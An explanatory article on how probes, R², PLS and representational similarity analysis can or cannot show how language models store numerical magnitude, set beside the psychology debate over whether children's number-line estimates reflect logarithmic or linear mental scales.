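# Telling real magnitude representations from surface-feature artifacts in language model probes

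## What can a readout show about how a number is stored?

A person who reads "20" normally knows roughly how much that is. Psychologists have long asked in what form people store this knowledge of magnitude, which is how large a quantity is, as distinct from the digits or words that express it. More recently, researchers have asked a similar question about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict text. The internal states of a person's mind or a model aren't labeled with what they represent, so researchers depend on a readout, meaning any procedure that turns an internal state into something they can observe.

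Inferring how a number is stored from an output requires an assumption about how the stored number produces that output. In the number line task, for example, a psychologist shows a child a line with 0 at one end and 100 at the other and asks where 20 belongs. If the child marks a point near the middle instead of a fifth of the way along, the psychologist may infer that small numbers take up more room than large ones in the child's mind. A researcher can make a similar inference about a language model using a linear probe, which is a set of weights fitted on other examples. She gives the model the sentence "The number 20 is a quantity", takes the list of numbers it computes when it reaches 20, multiplies each entry by its weight, and adds the products to get the probe's prediction. If the prediction is 21, she may infer that the model contains a number line.

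This comparison is only about methods of inference. It does not depend on children and language models handling numbers in the same way.

### From text to prediction

Language models process text as tokens, the units in their vocabulary, and different models split the same numeral differently. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tested two models of similar size on 26 numbers between 1 and 1000. Llama-3 treats 25 of them as single tokens, while Mistral splits every one into a leading space and separate digits, so 200 is one token in Llama-3 and four in Mistral.

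At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. Cacioli's two models each have 32 layers, and their hidden states have 4,096 entries. A hidden state in these models can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so researchers usually read a numeral at its last token, where the hidden state can reflect all the digits.

A linear probe multiplies each entry of a hidden state by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. With a hidden state of (4, 1, 7), weights of (0.5, −1, 0) and a constant of 0, the prediction is 1, which stands for the number 10 if the probe predicts base-10 logarithms. The researcher fits the probe by choosing the weights that minimise the squared error on training examples. A ridge probe minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, so a larger λ penalises large weights more. Zhu,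 Dai and Sui (2025), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, used a ridge probe with λ = 0.1 on numbers of two to ten digits, and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) describes one with λ = 1. Both probes predict the base-2 logarithm of the number, which keeps the largest values from dominating the fit.

The usual score for such a probe is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

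Here y is a true value, ŷ is the probe's prediction for it, and ȳ is the mean of the true values. For example, suppose the true values are the base-10 logarithms of 10, 100 and 1000, which are 1, 2 and 3, and the probe predicts 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0. The squared errors sum to 0.02 and the squared distances from the mean sum to 2, so R² is 1 − 0.02/2 = 0.99. A probe that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a probe with a larger total squared error than that scores below 0.

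A probe can have a high R² and still be imprecise when its targets cover a wide range. Suppose the targets are spread evenly over the base-2 logarithms of all numbers with two to ten digits, and the typical error is half a unit. R² is then about 0.997, but an error of half a unit means a guess that is 41 per cent too high or 29 per cent too low. Zhu and his co-authors found a high R² at every layer, but fewer than half of the predictions at each layer were within 1 per cent of the actual number.

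Spearman rank correlation compares the order of two lists and ignores the size of their values. It is 1 when the lists rank their items identically and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. Predictions of 1, 2 and 50 for the numbers 10, 100 and 1000 score 1. A high Spearman value is therefore good evidence of order but very weak evidence about spacing. Spacing distinguishes a linear number line from a logarithmic one, on which equal ratios span equal distances.

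Neither score means much if the probe has memorised its examples. Cacioli's probe had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, and R² was 1.0 at every layer. A probe with so many weights and so few numbers can generally fit any targets, even random ones, so Cacioli needed other evidence to decide which layers and directions mattered. Researchers guard against memorisation by scoring the probe on examples it did not see in training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) added a control task in which the labels are random, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. A linear probe labelled words by part of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy, against 71.2 per cent on the control task. Another probe reached 97.3 per cent on the real task but also 92.8 per cent on the control, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the hidden states.

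Some methods find directions in the hidden states before they predict anything. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most, without using a target. Partial least squares (PLS) finds directions that vary together with a target. In a simple example, each hidden state has only two entries. The first is 10 in English text and −10 in French text, and the second is 1, 2 or 3 when the number is 10, 100 or 1000. Across the six combinations, PCA picks out the first entry because it varies far more, while PLS picks out the second if its target is the logarithm of the number. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, preferred PLS for this reason when they looked for birth years, populations and coordinates in hidden states. Their target was the figure the model gave when asked, and when they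 shuffled those figures across examples, PLS found nothing predictive.

The shuffle rules out chance, but it does not show what the direction represents. In the toy example, suppose we replace the logarithms 1, 2 and 3 with the digit counts of the three numerals, which are 2, 3 and 4. Each target rises by exactly one, which leaves its covariance with every entry unchanged, so PLS returns the same direction. Digit count is a surface feature, meaning a property of the written input that can be read off without knowing the quantity. In *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) describe the same limit in their own significance tests for PLS. They treat a positive result as evidence that the directions predict the target better than chance, and the concept behind any one direction as a separate hypothesis that needs its own test.

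Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances and has no weights to fit. The researcher measures the distance between the hidden states of each pair of items, calculates the distance a theory predicts, and correlates the two sets of distances. According to *Representational geometry*, a review of the method in brain research, its main convenience is that researchers don't have to work out which unit in one system corresponds to which unit in another. For example, on a linear scale the gap from 100 to 200 is slightly larger than the gap from 10 to 100 (100 against 90), but on a base-10 logarithmic scale it is much smaller (0.3 against 1). If the hidden states lie 0.8 apart for 10 and 100, 0.3 for 100 and 200, and 1.0 for 10 and 200, their Spearman correlation is 1 with the logarithmic distances and 0.5 with the linear ones. This favours the logarithmic theory over the linear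 one but doesn't test any other theory.

### One curve, many stores

Write f(n) for the code in which a system stores the number n, and g for the readout. The observed response is

y = g(f(n))

and the trouble is that y alone does not fix f. Suppose someone marks 10, 100 and 1000 on a line from 1 to 1000, where correct marks would fall at about 0.01, 0.10 and 1.00 of its length. The marks actually fall at 0.33, 0.67 and 1.00. At least three combinations of store and readout produce them:

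| Store f(n) | Stored values s for 10, 100, 1000 | Readout g(s) | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| log₁₀ n | 1, 2, 3 | s / 3 | 0.33, 0.67, 1.00 |
| n | 10, 100, 1000 | log₁₀(s) / 3 | 0.33, 0.67, 1.00 |
| √n | 3.2, 10, 31.6 | 2 log₁₀(s) / 3 | 0.33, 0.67, 1.00 |

Infinitely many ways of storing a number can produce the same output, because the readout can undo any one-to-one recoding of the stored value. Anderson (1978) proved a general version of this in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, during a dispute over whether people store mental images as pictures or as abstract statements. His proof also covers the operations that a mind performs between input and response. For example, a system that rotates a picture of a letter in small steps can give the same answers, with the same reaction times, as one that changes an angle in a list of statements in equally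 small steps. Anderson concluded that behaviour can support a claim about a representation and a process together, but never about a representation alone.

Behaviour can still refute a particular pairing of store and readout. Marks at 0.01, 0.10 and 1.00, for example, would rule out a logarithmic store with a linear readout. To infer the store from the marks, the psychologist needs a reason to hold the readout g fixed. Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2009), in *Response to Comment on "Log or Linear?"*, state the usual assumption that people place a number at distances from the two ends that are proportional to its psychological distances from them, which makes g a straight line. If that holds, the marks follow the same curve as the store.

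Marks on a number line can misrepresent how numbers are stored for several reasons. Kopiske and Franz (2018), in *Comparing Symbolic and Nonsymbolic Number Lines*, describe one that doesn't depend on people using an odd strategy. If estimates scatter more widely as numbers grow, the end of the line cuts off more of the high guesses for large numbers than for small ones. The average mark for large numbers is then too low, and the responses form a curve even though the numbers are stored linearly. The step from numeral to stored magnitude can also fail. Chesney and Matthews (2013) point out that a young child who cannot name the numeral 74 has no particular reason to connect it with a definite magnitude, in which case the child's mark for 74 does not reflect a stored value of 74.

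Further data can narrow the choice, as when Kopiske and Franz kept the response bar the same and changed the input. When six adults placed digits between 1 and 200 on the bar, a straight line with a slope of 1.07 explained 99 per cent of the variance. In later experiments, clouds of dots produced a curve on the same kind of bar, so they attributed the curve to the step from the dots to the internal magnitude. The design is sensible because a distortion caused by the bar should have appeared in both sets of responses.

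Dehaene's group looked at the scatter of responses instead. If numbers are stored logarithmically with constant noise, responses should scatter equally at 10 and at 1000. A linear store with constant noise, read through a logarithm, would scatter them widely at 10 and hardly at all at 1000, so the two would be easy to tell apart. But if the noise in the linear store grows in proportion to the number, for example at 20 per cent of n, the scatter is again equal everywhere. The only difference left is a slight skew, because on the base-10 logarithmic scale 20 per cent too low is a distance of 0.097 and 20 per cent too high is only 0.079. Dehaene's group granted that the two theories often predict the same behaviour and proposed using this skew to separate them. They read the evidence so far as favouring the logarithm, though so small an effect is weak support for a theory of the mind.

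Anderson allowed that decisive physiological data could resolve the ambiguity, but thought it unlikely that anyone would have them soon. Researchers have something close for language models, because they can copy every hidden state in full and know g exactly, having written it themselves. The ambiguity remains in another form, because a hidden state is a long list of numbers and can support several scales at once. Suppose a model stores n as the pair (n, log₁₀ n), so that 100 becomes (100, 2). A probe with weights (1, 0) reads n perfectly, and a probe with weights (0, 1) reads its logarithm perfectly. Two researchers could therefore study the same hidden states and report different number lines, one linear and one logarithmic, each with an R² of 1.

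The word "linear" adds to the confusion. When Zhu and his colleagues say that models encode numbers linearly, they mean that a weighted sum is enough to recover a number's value, which their probe recovers as a logarithm. A weighted sum is also not always the best readout. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), a probe built from sine waves consistently beat a linear one on the same number vectors.

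### Present, arranged, used

Reports of number lines in models tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the hidden state contains information about the quantity. The second is that hidden states are arranged by magnitude, with larger quantities further along a line. The third is that the model uses this arrangement to produce its output.

Finding a number's magnitude in a model reveals little about how the model stores it, because the input text already contains that information. The digits of 200, for example, determine its magnitude. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarizing earlier work, notes that a flexible enough probe can recover any property computable from the input, and that accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a stated control. A failed linear probe is also hard to interpret, since it shows only that a linear probe could not find the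 property at that point in the model.

A linear probe can recover the magnitudes of numbers even if the model does not arrange them by magnitude. For example, a model could give each of 26 numbers its own entry in the hidden state, set to 1 for that number and 0 for the rest. A probe could then reproduce all 26 logarithms by using them as its weights. But every number would be equally far from every other, with 10 no closer to 15 than to 1000, and the probe would have no basis for predicting the logarithm of a 27th. Measuring distances between hidden states or testing the probe on unseen numbers would expose this case, but neither would expose an ordering that comes from digit count or some other surface feature.

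Finding information in a model's state does not establish that the model uses it. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. People use only the street information to get around, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. On Yetman's account, a state is a representation if it carries the information, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A probe directly tests only the first condition. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this gap to the procedure, since the researcher fits the probe after the model has been trained and the probe's score does not take the model's own task into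 account.

A probe can decode a property that the model doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on a task while another property of the input varied at random and had no bearing on the right answer. Their probes could still decode that property, though less well when the models had smaller hidden states. To show that a model uses a property, a researcher has to make a causal intervention, which means changing part of a hidden state and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Heinzerling and Inui did this for birth years by pushing hidden states along the directions that PLS had found and recording which year the model then gave.

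## Why did psychologists infer a shift from logarithmic to linear number lines in children?

Young children mark small numbers much too far along a number line. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *Early Development of Estimation Skills*, a young child puts 15 on a line from 0 to 100 at about where 60 belongs, while an older child puts it near its correct position. A logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 would put 15 about where 59 belongs on the child's line, close to the younger child's mark.

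According to the representational shift account, this change happens because young children rely on stored magnitudes with logarithmic spacing and, with age and schooling, come to rely on ones with linear spacing. Chesney and Matthews note that the account ties the early magnitudes to the system people use to judge the number of dots in a display without counting. Kanayet and Opfer (2009), in *Why Children's Number-line Estimates Follow Fechner's Law*, compare these early magnitudes with those of pigeons, rats and chimpanzees. They expect children to become linear on short ranges first, because small numbers appear far more often in text and speech, so children have more chances to notice that the logarithmic scale is misleading.

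### Two models that comparison tasks could not separate

People are slower and less accurate at comparing two numbers when the numbers are close together or large. They find 9 and 7 harder to compare than 9 and 5, and harder than 5 and 3. Before the number line studies, psychologists had two models that explained this.

In the logarithmic ruler model, the mind spaces numbers logarithmically, with the same amount of noise at every number. The natural logarithms of 9 and 7 differ by 0.25 and those of 5 and 3 by 0.51, so 9 and 7 are easier to confuse. In the accumulator model, the spacing is linear but the noise grows in proportion to the number, a pattern called scalar variability. Both pairs are then 2 apart, but if the noise is 20 per cent of the number, it is 1.8 at 9 and only 1 at 5, so 9 and 7 are again easier to confuse.

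The number line task seemed able to distinguish between the models because children answer by marking a position. If they copy the stored position onto a line from 0 to 1000, the logarithmic ruler model predicts that they will mark 150 at 725. The accumulator model predicts that their marks for 150 will average 150, and that marks will scatter more widely as the numbers increase.

### The 2003 experiment

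Robert Siegler and John Opfer ran this test in *The Development of Numerical Estimation* (2003) with second, fourth and sixth graders (roughly 8, 10 and 12 years old) and with adults. Participants saw a blank line with 0 at one end and either 100 or 1000 at the other, and marked where a given number belonged.

For each age group, the analysis takes the median mark for every number and compares two formulas:

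y = k ln x + b (logarithmic)

y = mx + b (linear)

In both formulas, x is the number shown and y is the number that belongs at the marked place. Each formula has two adjustable values, so a higher R² for one can't be due to extra adjustable values. Researchers then fit both formulas to each person's marks separately, because medians can form a smooth curve that no single child produced.

*Numerical Estimation Under Supervision* (Opfer and Thompson, 2014) reports that, on the 0–1000 line, a logarithmic formula fitted better than a linear one for over 90 per cent of second graders. The reverse was true of sixth graders and adults, and fourth graders split about evenly. Neither the logarithmic ruler model nor the accumulator model had predicted the whole pattern. The second graders' curves matched the logarithmic ruler, but the older groups' marks were linear and lacked the growing scatter that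 the accumulator model requires. Siegler and Opfer concluded that people have more than one representation of number and choose between them.

The best evidence that children choose between logarithmic and linear representations came from children who did both tasks. *Developmental and Individual Differences in Pure Numerical Estimation* (Booth and Siegler, 2006) reports that almost half of the second graders in the 2003 study produced a linear pattern on the 0–100 line and a logarithmic one on the 0–1000 line. Clumsiness or a misunderstanding of the instructions should have distorted their estimates on both lines.

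### What the inference assumes

Kanayet and Opfer state that the task tests the two models if there is a "one-to-one mapping between position estimates and internal representations". A one-to-one mapping can still be nonlinear, so the argument depends on the stronger assumption that the mapping is linear.

Opfer and Thompson support this by arguing that people perceive line length without compressing or stretching it, so the line itself should not add a curve. This addresses the response but explains little about how a child gets from "150" to a place on the line. Slusser, Santiago and Barth (2013), in *Developmental Change in Numerical Estimation*, object that the account treats marks as direct readouts of stored magnitudes when children may be judging a part against a whole. They also question the argument from scatter. The ends of the line limit how far marks for large numbers can spread,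 so the older groups' even scatter doesn't rule out noise that increases with number size in the stored magnitudes.

To defend the accumulator model, Cantlon and colleagues (2009) proposed another explanation, that children store numbers linearly, with noise that grows with the number, but place each number on the line by how similar it seems to each end. Because the noise is so large at high numbers, 150 overlaps more with 1000 than with 1, and the child marks it too far to the right. This predicts a curve on the 0–1000 line even if children don't store numbers logarithmically.

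Kanayet and Opfer tested the proposal by also giving second graders two unfamiliar lines, from 900 to 1000 and from 900 to 1900. Cantlon's version predicts that marks on the first line will bunch around 950, because every number should overlap heavily with both ends. The children spread their marks out instead. The logarithmic prediction differed from their median marks by 8 units on average, and the accumulator prediction differed by 23.

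This is good evidence against that version of the accumulator but much weaker evidence for logarithms. A logarithmic curve is nearly straight between 900 and 1000, placing 950 at 51 per cent of the line, so a linear store with a plain readout would fit about as well. A line from 900 to 1900 is more informative because the curve places its midpoint, 1400, at 59 per cent. The logarithmic model's lead on that line was small, with an average miss of 151 units against 173, and Kanayet and Opfer describe it as only nominal.

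### Younger children and other kinds of answer

If experience with a range of numbers drives the shift, children should make it at a younger age on a shorter line. Siegler and Booth (2004) found this on the 0–100 line, where most kindergartners produced logarithmic patterns, first graders were divided, and most second graders produced linear patterns. Booth and Siegler repeated the study with 90 children and added a second experiment with 58 children on the 0–1000 line. For each formula, the table gives the share of children whose marks it fitted better.

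| Line | School grade | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Kindergarten | 80% | 15% |
| 0–100 | First | 40% | 56% |
| 0–100 | Second | 26% | 74% |
| 0–100 | Third | 14% | 86% |
| 0–1000 | Second | 60% | 40% |
| 0–1000 | Fourth | 11% | 89% |

Drawing on later studies, Opfer and Thompson place the shift from logarithmic to linear estimates before kindergarten for numbers up to 10 and between third and sixth grade for numbers up to 100,000. Booth and Siegler argue that if a single maturational change or a general insight into the decimal system caused the shift, it would happen at the same age for every range.

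These percentages may make the change look more abrupt than it was, because sorting children by the better-fitting formula puts every child in one group or the other, even those whose marks lie in between. Among first graders, the two formulas fitted almost equally well on average, with a mean individual R² of 0.77 for the linear formula and 0.75 for the logarithmic one. Kindergartners' medians fitted the logarithmic formula well (0.92), but individual kindergartners averaged only 0.49 on it and 0.36 on the linear one, so many of them were marking the line rather erratically. Booth and Siegler also tried no other formula in which equal steps take up less room as numbers grow, so the logarithm's better fit shows that the marks were compressed, but not that the compression was logarithmic.

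Their second experiment also tested whether the pattern depends on marking a line. In one task, children saw a very short line labelled "1 zip" and a 34-centimetre line labelled "1,000 zips", then drew lines for other numbers of zips. In another, they held down a button to fill a box with a requested number of dots, with an empty box and a box of 1,000 dots in view. The results changed in much the same way as on the number line. For the drawn lines, the share of children whose answers fit a logarithmic formula better than a linear one fell from 70 per cent in second grade to 22 per cent in fourth. For the dots, the linear formula's R² on the median answers rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the logarithmic formula's fell from 0.90 to 0.78.

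Because the results of the three tasks agree, a quirk of any one response is unlikely to have caused the curves. But each task showed the child what roughly 0 and 1000 looked like, so a shared habit of judging numbers against a maximum could have shaped all three results.

### Correcting a single mark

Comparisons between age groups cannot show how any one child changes. Opfer and Siegler (2005), in *Microgenetic Changes in Representations of Numerical Magnitude*, tried to cause the shift in 61 second graders whose marks on the 0–1000 line had fitted the logarithmic formula better than the linear one.

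The psychologists compared the two curves to choose which of the children's estimates to correct. A logarithmic curve that reaches 1000 at x = 1000 is y = 144.76 ln x. It is farthest from the correct line, y = x, near 150, where it is about 575 units too high. At both 5 and 725, it is about 228 too high. If a correction works by exposing the conflict between the two scales, it should work best at 150.

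After the child marked a number, the experimenter laid a ruler over the line and showed where that number belonged and which number belonged at the child's mark. Separate groups received corrections near 5, 150 or 725, and a fourth group did the same problems without correction. After a single correction, the children marked ten other numbers without help. The linear formula fitted better than the logarithmic one for 85 per cent of the children corrected at 150, 40 per cent of those corrected at 725, 33 per cent of those corrected at 5, and none of the uncorrected group. By the third round the figures were 77, 53, 56 and 7 per cent, in the same order, so the gap between the group corrected at 150 and the other corrected groups had narrowed.

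Unexpectedly, children also improved more on some numbers far from the corrected ones than on numbers close to them. Children corrected near 5 made 4 to 18 per cent of the possible improvement on 2, 5 and 18, but 25 to 36 per cent on 147, 150 and 163. In the group corrected near 725, numbers further from the corrected ones improved more. If children had only been repairing marks near the correction, the closest numbers should have improved most.

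The uncorrected group makes practice an unlikely explanation, and the speed and breadth of the change are hard to explain by learning one number at a time. Opfer and Siegler propose that the children already used linear magnitudes on shorter ranges and extended them to the longer one. This avoids the implausible claim that one correction rewrote the stored magnitudes of hundreds of numbers. The experiment therefore shows a sudden change in how children treat the whole line, which either a switch between two stored scales or a switch between two ways of placing marks would produce.

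### Adults with little schooling

Children in the United States grow up with rulers, page numbers and lifts, so studies of them cannot separate the effects of age from those of exposure to linear scales. Dehaene, Izard and colleagues, in *Log or Linear?* (2008), therefore tested 33 adults and children of the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words and little access to formal education. A screen showed a line with one dot at the left end and ten dots at the right. Participants saw or heard other numbers as dots, tones, or words in Mundurucu or Portuguese, and pointed to where each belonged on the line. The two training trials used only the ends of the line, so nobody had shown them where the numbers in between belonged.

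The Mundurucu put larger numbers further right, but placed 3 or 4 near the middle of the line instead of 5 or 6. This fits a logarithmic scale, on which the midpoint between 1 and 10 is 3.2. Dehaene's group fitted the responses with both a linear and a logarithmic term, and the logarithmic term contributed significantly for every kind of stimulus, though only marginally for Portuguese words. Even participants over 40 showed this logarithmic pattern, so brain maturation alone evidently does not produce a linear number line.

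American adults placed numerals and small sets of dots linearly, but their responses also curved for tones and for sets of 10 to 100 dots. The most educated Mundurucu placed Portuguese numerals linearly but Mundurucu numerals and dots logarithmically. A fixed distortion in pointing cannot explain this difference, because the same people used the same line each time. Mundurucu with one or two years of schooling placed Portuguese numerals logarithmically too, and those with no schooling placed them almost at random, probably because they did not know the words.

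Dehaene's group concluded that two mental scales coexist and that the logarithmic one comes first. They based this partly on recordings of single neurons whose responses to number form symmetrical curves on a logarithmic axis. These recordings are direct evidence of a compressed code somewhere in the brain, but not that people use it when they hear a Portuguese numeral. Schooling may have changed the magnitudes people store for those numerals, or it may have taught people to space consecutive numerals equally on a line. In *Response to Nuñez*, Izard, Dehaene and colleagues accept that the Mundurucu have not mastered the formal properties of number lines or logarithms. They call the logarithmic placement an intuition, meaning that it comes spontaneously and feels right.

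### Links with arithmetic and memory

Psychologists also pointed to tasks that don't involve a line. In Booth and Siegler's first experiment, the R² of the linear formula correlated with school mathematics test scores in every grade, at between 0.44 and 0.54. Teachers can therefore use linear marks as a sign of progress, but any skill that helps with both tasks would produce the same correlation. Georges and Schiltz (2021) found that marks on lines with two labelled ends were related to subtraction only in children whose marks fitted a model of proportion judgment, and they suspect that proportional reasoning explains the link.

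Memory gives a sharper test of the logarithmic ruler. If large numbers are stored closer together, children should confuse them with their neighbours more often than small ones. Thompson and Opfer (2016), in *Learning Linear Spatial-Numeric Associations Improves Accuracy of Memory for Numbers*, read short stories to kindergartners, second graders and adults and asked them to recall the numbers. For numbers above 150, people who had placed their marks logarithmically on a number line were wrong by an average of 31 per cent of the 1000-point range, against 13 per cent for people who had placed them linearly. Below 150 the two groups did about equally well. A general difference in memory could also produce this pattern if small numbers are easy for everyone. Thompson and Opfer answer that the same child can place marks linearly on one line and logarithmically on another, which a general ability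 such as working memory cannot explain. This is a good answer for the marks, but it does not show what causes the mistakes in recall.

To test whether learning the linear scale improves memory for numbers, Thompson and Opfer randomly chose about half of 87 children and corrected their number line marks. The 31 children whose marks were linear afterwards recalled large numbers better than the rest, with errors of 24 per cent against 35 per cent. Thompson and Opfer concluded that learning the scale had probably improved memory. But children who learn quickly from corrections may also remember numbers better, and random assignment controls for this only when comparing all the children who received corrections with all those who did not. Those two groups had memory errors of 18 and 19 per cent, which do not differ reliably.

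## Could children's way of doing the task produce the same curves?

To place 20 on a line from 0 to 100, a child has to judge how much 20 is and how much 100 is, then divide the line in the same ratio. Hilary Barth and Annie Paladino argued in 2011 that biases in this comparison can produce the curves that other psychologists had taken as signs that children store numbers on a logarithmic scale. Slusser and colleagues then tested this idea, known as the proportion judgment account, on children aged 5 to 10. If the account is right, children's marks can straighten with age without the children switching from one stored scale to another.

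### How judging proportions bends the line

The account builds on Stevens' power law, a formula for how people judge quantities such as brightness, length and area. It gives the judged size of x as a·x^b, where a sets the units and b measures the bias. When b is below 1, judgments grow more slowly than the quantity itself. Spence adapted the law to proportions in 1990. He assumed that people judge both the part, x, and the rest of the whole, R − x, with the same bias, and answer with the part's share of the total. On a line from 0 to R, the mark then falls at

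y = R·x^b / (x^b + (R − x)^b)

The constant a appears in every term and cancels, which leaves b as the only adjustable value.

If R is 100 and b is 0.5, the formula uses square roots. The square roots of 20 and 80 are 4.47 and 8.94, so the share for 20 is 4.47/13.42 and the mark falls at 33. For 80, the share is 8.94/13.42 and the mark falls at 67. A pure logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 would put 20 at 65 and 80 at 95. Both formulas put 20 too far to the right, but only the proportion formula puts 80 too far to the left.

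This is the one-cycle version, in which the pattern of errors runs once along the line. In the two-cycle version, the child also uses the midpoint as a landmark and judges each number within its own half. Below 50, the mark falls at 50·x^b / (x^b + (50 − x)^b). Above 50, the child does the same with x − 50 and adds 50. A very young child may have little idea how much 100 is and judge each number on its own, so that the marks follow the plain power law. The table compares the four formulas with b = 0.5, and with a chosen so that the plain power law puts 100 at the end of the line.

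| Formula | 10 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 50 | 65 | 85 | 95 | 98 |
| Plain power law | 32 | 45 | 71 | 89 | 95 |
| One-cycle | 25 | 33 | 50 | 67 | 75 |
| Two-cycle | 17 | 22 | 50 | 78 | 83 |

Children can therefore improve either by using more landmarks or as b gradually rises towards 1. At b = 1, the one-cycle and two-cycle formulas both become the correct line, y = x.

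The theories' predictions differ most for numbers in the top quarter of the line, where the logarithm predicts marks that are too high and both cyclic formulas, with b below 1, predict marks that are too low. Researchers who wanted to separate a logarithm from a straight line had mostly tested small numbers, so they could easily have missed low marks near the top. For the youngest children the predictions hardly differ, since the plain power law and the logarithm bend the same way. On the 0–100 line, the power law had an R² of 0.866 on the median marks of Slusser's five-year-olds and the logarithm had 0.864, though those medians came from only five children.

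### Numbers spread evenly along the line

Slusser's group spread the test numbers roughly evenly and tested each child on a familiar range and a less familiar one. The table shows each formula's R² on the older children's median marks.

| Age | Line | Logarithmic | Linear | One-cycle | Two-cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | 0–100 | 0.856 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.990 |
| 7–8 | 0–1000 | 0.560 | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.994 |
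| 8–10 | 0–1000 | 0.482 | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.990 |
| 8–10 | 0–100,000 | 0.309 | 0.970 | 0.965 | 0.989 |

The logarithm fits poorly in every row, but the two-cycle formula fits only slightly better than a straight line. On the 0–100 line, the best-fitting b for the 7- and 8-year-olds was 0.67, which puts 10 at 14 and 40 at 36. The case for two cycles on that line therefore depends on errors of about four units.

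These children also look far more advanced than the second graders in earlier studies, most of whom produced logarithmic patterns on the 0–1000 line. One reason may be the practice trial. Before each range, the experimenter asked where the halfway number belonged, then showed the child a line marked in the middle and explained why the number went there. *Varieties of Numerical Estimation* (Qin, Kim and Opfer, 2017) reports that Opfer's group argued this gives children an extra landmark, which should make their marks more linear. The objection is plausible, because pointing out the midpoint makes a midpoint pattern more likely. But the hint alone evidently doesn't produce the pattern, since the 5- and 6-year-olds got the same hint, and on the 0–100 line the two-cycle formula fitted their medians worst of all, with an R² of 0.766.

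Unexpectedly, the ten-year-olds' b rose past 1, to 1.24 on the 0–1000 line and 1.40 on the 0–100,000 line, so they put small numbers too far left and large ones too far right. Slusser and colleagues suggest that older children overcorrect for a bias they have partly noticed, but they call this speculative. The formula can fit errors in either direction, so its good fit to the ten-year-olds supports the account less than its fit to the younger children, whose direction of error the account had predicted.

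The value of b seems to reflect both how children handle numbers and how they handle space. Slusser's group advise against reading it directly as a measure of how compressed a child's stored magnitudes are, because children and adults show similar biases in tasks without numbers, such as marking a remembered position in a narrow space. But a purely spatial bias should be the same for every range, since the printed line is the same, and 21 of the 23 children who followed the same version of the formula on both ranges had a b closer to 1 on the familiar one. If b were a direct measure of compression, the proportion account would keep the compression and drop only the sudden shift.

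### Overfitting

Opfer, Siegler and Young replied to Barth and Paladino in 2011 that the cyclic formulas were fitting noise. A wavy curve can follow accidental bumps in the data yet predict new marks poorly. To test this, they used leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one number, fits the formula to the rest, predicts the missing mark, and repeats for every number. On data compiled from earlier studies, the results favoured the representational shift account.

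Barth, Slusser and colleagues (2011), in *A sense of proportion*, objected to the data, the error measure and the grouping of the children. The earlier studies had few numbers near the top of the line, where the proportion formulas make their most distinctive predictions. The error measure was a percentage of the true number, so answering 4 for 3 counted as a 33 per cent error and answering 91 for 90 as about 1 per cent. This also gave the top of the line little weight. Opfer's group had sorted children into logarithmic and linear groups before fitting, which adds flexibility that cross-validation cannot penalise if the sorting comes first.

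When Barth's group cross-validated Barth and Paladino's data, with squared errors and no sorting, the two-cycle formula predicted seven-year-olds' marks best. Its mean squared error was 13.6 (a typical error of 3.7 units), compared with 15.5 (3.9 units) for a straight line and 236.5 (15.4 units) for a logarithm. For five-year-olds, the typical error was 5.1 units for the plain power law and 5.9 for the logarithm. The proportion account therefore probably didn't succeed on these data by fitting noise, though its lead over a straight line for seven-year-olds was only about a quarter of a unit.

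The complaint about sorting also applies, in a milder form, to the proportion account. Each cyclic formula has one adjustable value and a straight line has two, so the cyclic formulas are not especially flexible individually. But the proportion account has three formulas that could fit each child, and the shift account has two. If all five were equally likely to fit best by chance, one of the proportion account's formulas would fit best for 60 per cent of children. One of them did for 65 per cent of Slusser's 5- and 6-year-olds on the 0–100 line and 77 per cent of the 52 older children on the 0–1000 line. The 77 per cent is respectable evidence for the proportion account, but the 65 per cent is very close to chance.

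### Removing the end of the line

If the labelled end causes the curve, removing it should change the curve. Cohen and Blanc-Goldhammer designed an unbounded line to test this in 2011. *Unbounding the mental number line* describes the line as starting at 0 and showing the distance from 0 to 1, with no fixed endpoint. If that distance is one centimetre, 15 belongs 15 centimetres from the start. People's errors showed no sign of landmarks, and their marks scattered more widely as the numbers grew. The accumulator model predicts this pattern, and Cohen and Blanc-Goldhammer concluded that the unbounded line was a purer measure of how people store magnitude.

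Cohen and Sarnecka (2014), in *Children's number-line estimation shows development of measurement skills (not number representations)*, tested children on bounded and unbounded number lines. Performance changed markedly with age on the bounded line but stayed fairly constant on the unbounded one. They attribute this difference to the bounded line requiring subtraction or division, while the unbounded one requires only addition. In their view, children get better at measuring, but their understanding of the quantities may hardly change.

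The unbounded line also introduces its own distortions. A person who steps along it and misjudges the unit by 10 per cent will be 1.5 units off at 15 and 3 units off at 30. Marks from many such people would scatter in proportion to the number, however noisy their stored magnitudes were. So the growing scatter is consistent with the accumulator model but is not strong evidence for it.

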